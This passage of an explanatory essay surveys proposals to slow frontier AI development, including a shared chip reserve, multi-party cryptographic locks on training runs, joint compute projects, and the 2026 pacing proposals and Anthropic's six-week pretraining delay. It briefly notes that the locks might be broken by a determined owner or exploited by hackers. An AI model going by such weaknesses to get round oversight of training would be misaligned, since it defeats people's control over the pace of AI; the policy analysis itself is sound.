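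Somebody would have to settle such disputes, but Sastry and colleagues do not propose a voting rule. EuroHPC weights some votes by members' financial contributions, which here would give the biggest buyers the most say over their own limits. A board of officials with fixed terms, like the ECB's, would avoid this.

Even a well-designed board could hold back a whole industry, and perhaps deny compute to a company that the government disliked. Sastry and colleagues write that society rarely gives policymakers control over the pace of an entire technical field, and they leave open whether it should here.

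### When a buyer or a chip-making country stays out

Suppose five developers each order 100,000 chips every six months, and the reserve delivers half of what its members order. One developer stays out and keeps buying directly from the manufacturers. The four members receive 50,000 chips each and the outsider receives 100,000. Total deliveries fall by 40 percent, not much less than the 50 percent cut if all five took part.

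But the most capable models usually come from the companies with the most compute, and after two years the outsider would have received twice as many chips as any member. The reserve would have slowed the four members while leaving the outsider free to take the lead. The members would probably not put up with this for long.

If the reserve bought the manufacturers' entire output, the outsider would get no chips at all, which is worse than getting half an order. Sastry and colleagues suggest making the reserve the main or only source of advanced chips as an incentive to join. Chips would then be a strong members-only benefit, and the body would not need to fine developers for staying out.

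However, somebody would have to stop the manufacturers from selling to the outsider, which would pay a high price for chips that its rivals could not get. The reserve would therefore need binding power over manufacturers, even if developers were free to stay out. Binding manufacturers may be easier than binding developers, since only a few companies carry out the critical steps of production and they need large factories that governments can inspect. In the United States, the Defense Production Act already allows the government to have its orders for standard products filled first.

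American law cannot make a factory in China sell to the reserve. China's Huawei makes AI chips, although far fewer than the American company Nvidia sells. Suppose the countries in the reserve produce 90 of every 100 units of new computing power and China produces the other 10. If the reserve holds back half of its members' output, 55 units reach the market, and China's share rises from 10 to 18 percent even though it produces no more than before.

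The shortage would also send customers to Chinese manufacturers. After OPEC pushed up the price of oil in the 1970s, producers outside the group drilled in places such as the North Sea and Alaska, and by the mid-1980s OPEC had lost a large part of its market. Chip factories are harder to build than oil wells, so the loss might take longer, but if a reserve kept chips scarce for years, high prices would help fund its competitors' efforts to build them.

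Restrictions on selling chips to China have a similar effect because they encourage the country to develop its own, which Sastry and colleagues list among the drawbacks of export controls. Amodei wants to negotiate with China but also supports limits on its access to chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These aims conflict to some extent. Chinese developers might accept inspections in exchange for access to better chips, but only if the United States were willing to sell to them, and the offer will be worth less as Huawei's chips improve.

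Better software also weakens control over supply, since developers need fewer computations each year to reach a given level of performance. Sastry and colleagues expect the few companies with the most chips to keep producing the most capable models, as long as adding compute continues to improve them. In that case, a reserve could still slow the leaders, but it could not stop other developers from eventually reaching a level of performance that is dangerous today.

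### Votes and vetoes over training runs

Sastry and colleagues also describe a way to control individual training runs, whereas a reserve controls only how many chips a developer gets. Manufacturers would modify AI chips so that a very large job could start only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic keys. Government regulators, independent auditors or an international body might hold the keys. Some nuclear weapons have similar locks, which require more than one authorised person to open them.

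A developer that lost such a vote could not simply ignore the decision, because its chips would not run the job. But the chips developers already own have no such lock. Nobody has shown that the lock would stop an owner determined to break it, and it might give hackers a new way to disable a data centre. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and think only extreme circumstances might justify it.

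The results would depend heavily on how many approvals a run needed. Suppose five key holders judge independently, and each has a 10 percent chance of rejecting a safe run and a 30 percent chance of approving a dangerous one.

| Approvals needed | Safe runs blocked | Dangerous runs approved |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 41% | 0.2% |
| Any three | 0.9% | 16% |

If every key holder has a veto, almost all dangerous runs are blocked, but so are two-fifths of the safe ones. Sastry and colleagues see the same tradeoff in political terms. The lock would prevent one developer from taking a risk on everyone's behalf, but any party with a veto could block useful work, perhaps for reasons unrelated to safety. The figures assume that the key holders make mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same faulty test, five approvals would provide little more protection than one.

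Key holders would need to know a good deal about a run to judge it, and the developer would want to keep much of that secret. This is a strong reason not to give keys to competitors, who could learn from the details and would benefit from delaying the run. Researchers may be able to design cryptographic proofs that confirm particular facts about a run without revealing anything else, but this needs more work.

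Countries could also build one large AI computing centre together, known as a "CERN for AI". They would share its results, and the project could pause before its next stage if a member had serious safety concerns. Each country could increase its contribution gradually as the others increased theirs. The more a country put in, the less likely it would be to have a secret project of similar size. But Sastry and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, putting AI under one organisation could help an oppressive government monopolise it.

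### The calls to slow down in 2026

Reserves, locks and joint projects all need governments, and in 2026 some people in the industry hoped that companies could show restraint sooner. In August, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but he noted that the companies had no formal agreement. A few quiet weeks are weak evidence of restraint, because developers may have had nothing ready to release.

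In his September essay, Amodei argued for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He thought progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also thought an extra year or two of safety research before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

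Amodei proposed three steps, not necessarily in order. In the first, companies would admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic promised to do. In the second, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, and governments would help where laws hindered this. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

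Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, who backed the proposal along with Musk and Hassabis, also promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI. That promise is better evidence of restraint than the statements of support, which required no action. However, the AI commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies have since given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

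Opponents in the United States and China each saw restraint as benefiting the other country. President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that he feared losing ground to China. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

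Some researchers thought the proposal did not go far enough. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, had called in July for delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined the American law he thought was needed to make every company comply. One of his proposals was a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic would begin with 14 days as an experiment.

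The law could also limit capabilities more directly, either by capping the compute that companies spend on improving their models or by blocking models that pass a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers blocking and would let an agency set the levels. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, prefers caps on compute. He expects blocking to lead to disputes over whether a particular model is safe enough, because the science of assessing risk is still poor. Inspectors would make fewer such judgements under a cap, although they would still have to decide which research counts as improving capabilities.

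OpenAI published its own ideas a few hours after Amodei's essay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes a ceiling on how far AI may surpass people, which developers could raise in stages as their safety methods improved. OpenAI would track capability by how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, though its chief scientist conceded that companies calculate this differently. OpenAI did not explain what should happen to a company that exceeded the ceiling.

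### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from large amounts of data. Smaller experiments continued. The company wanted time to align the model better and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. UA.News reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees.

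*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay very substantial. He writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, losing the full six weeks would cut it by about half.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when pretraining begins. The company also released new models in September and November. But the post points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus, which the company had a legal duty to get right, is therefore the best evidence that this voluntary delay happened.

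Anthropic's conduct goes somewhat beyond what Barrett's models predict for a company that cares only about its own profits. According to Tech Trenches, the company had offered in June to slow down only if every rival did too, whereas the delay had no such condition. But the delay also served Anthropic's interests, because better protection against theft helps it keep its most valuable property.

Lifland's group modelled how much time this and other measures would gain.

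| Measure | What it would postpone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| A 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout AI's rapid improvement | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| A 60–90-day waiting period from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
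| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

Each median comes from a wide range of possible results. Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low. He calls the assumptions behind the longest waiting period generous, since that period would have to cover every small improvement to a model. The group campaigns for a much longer slowdown than Amodei wants, so it has some reason to find his measures inadequate.

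If the estimate is right, a 42-day delay to one training run postpones the danger by about 5 to 7 percent of that time. Companies' announcements are therefore a poor guide to how much time a pause will gain. A shared body that restricted only pretraining could also gain little time, because developers would move their people and chips to other research.

But the estimate does not measure how much is lost when a company acts alone. Anthropic's delay had little effect partly because its research continued, and a six-week pretraining delay at every company might also achieve little if they all kept up their other work. To isolate the value of joint action, the forecasters would have to compare the effects of the same policy at one company and at all of them. Their estimate also leaves out the main purpose of the delay. If the extra six weeks prevented someone from stealing the model, they would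 be worth far more than two or three days.

The model also cannot predict whether others will follow. Amodei has long argued that good practices spread because companies compete for staff and customers who value them. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators fits this theory, but rivals have less reason to copy a delay, since a company that keeps training gains customers while Anthropic waits. Sastry and colleagues think rules binding every developer could solve this problem, but doubt that such rules are feasible across rival blocs of countries.

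Whether China must take part depends largely on how long safety work will take. Amodei believes the right choices could make the risks of AI very small, and most of his proposals could begin with American law. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China. If Amodei is right that the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, a purely American limit could not last much longer than that without letting China catch up.
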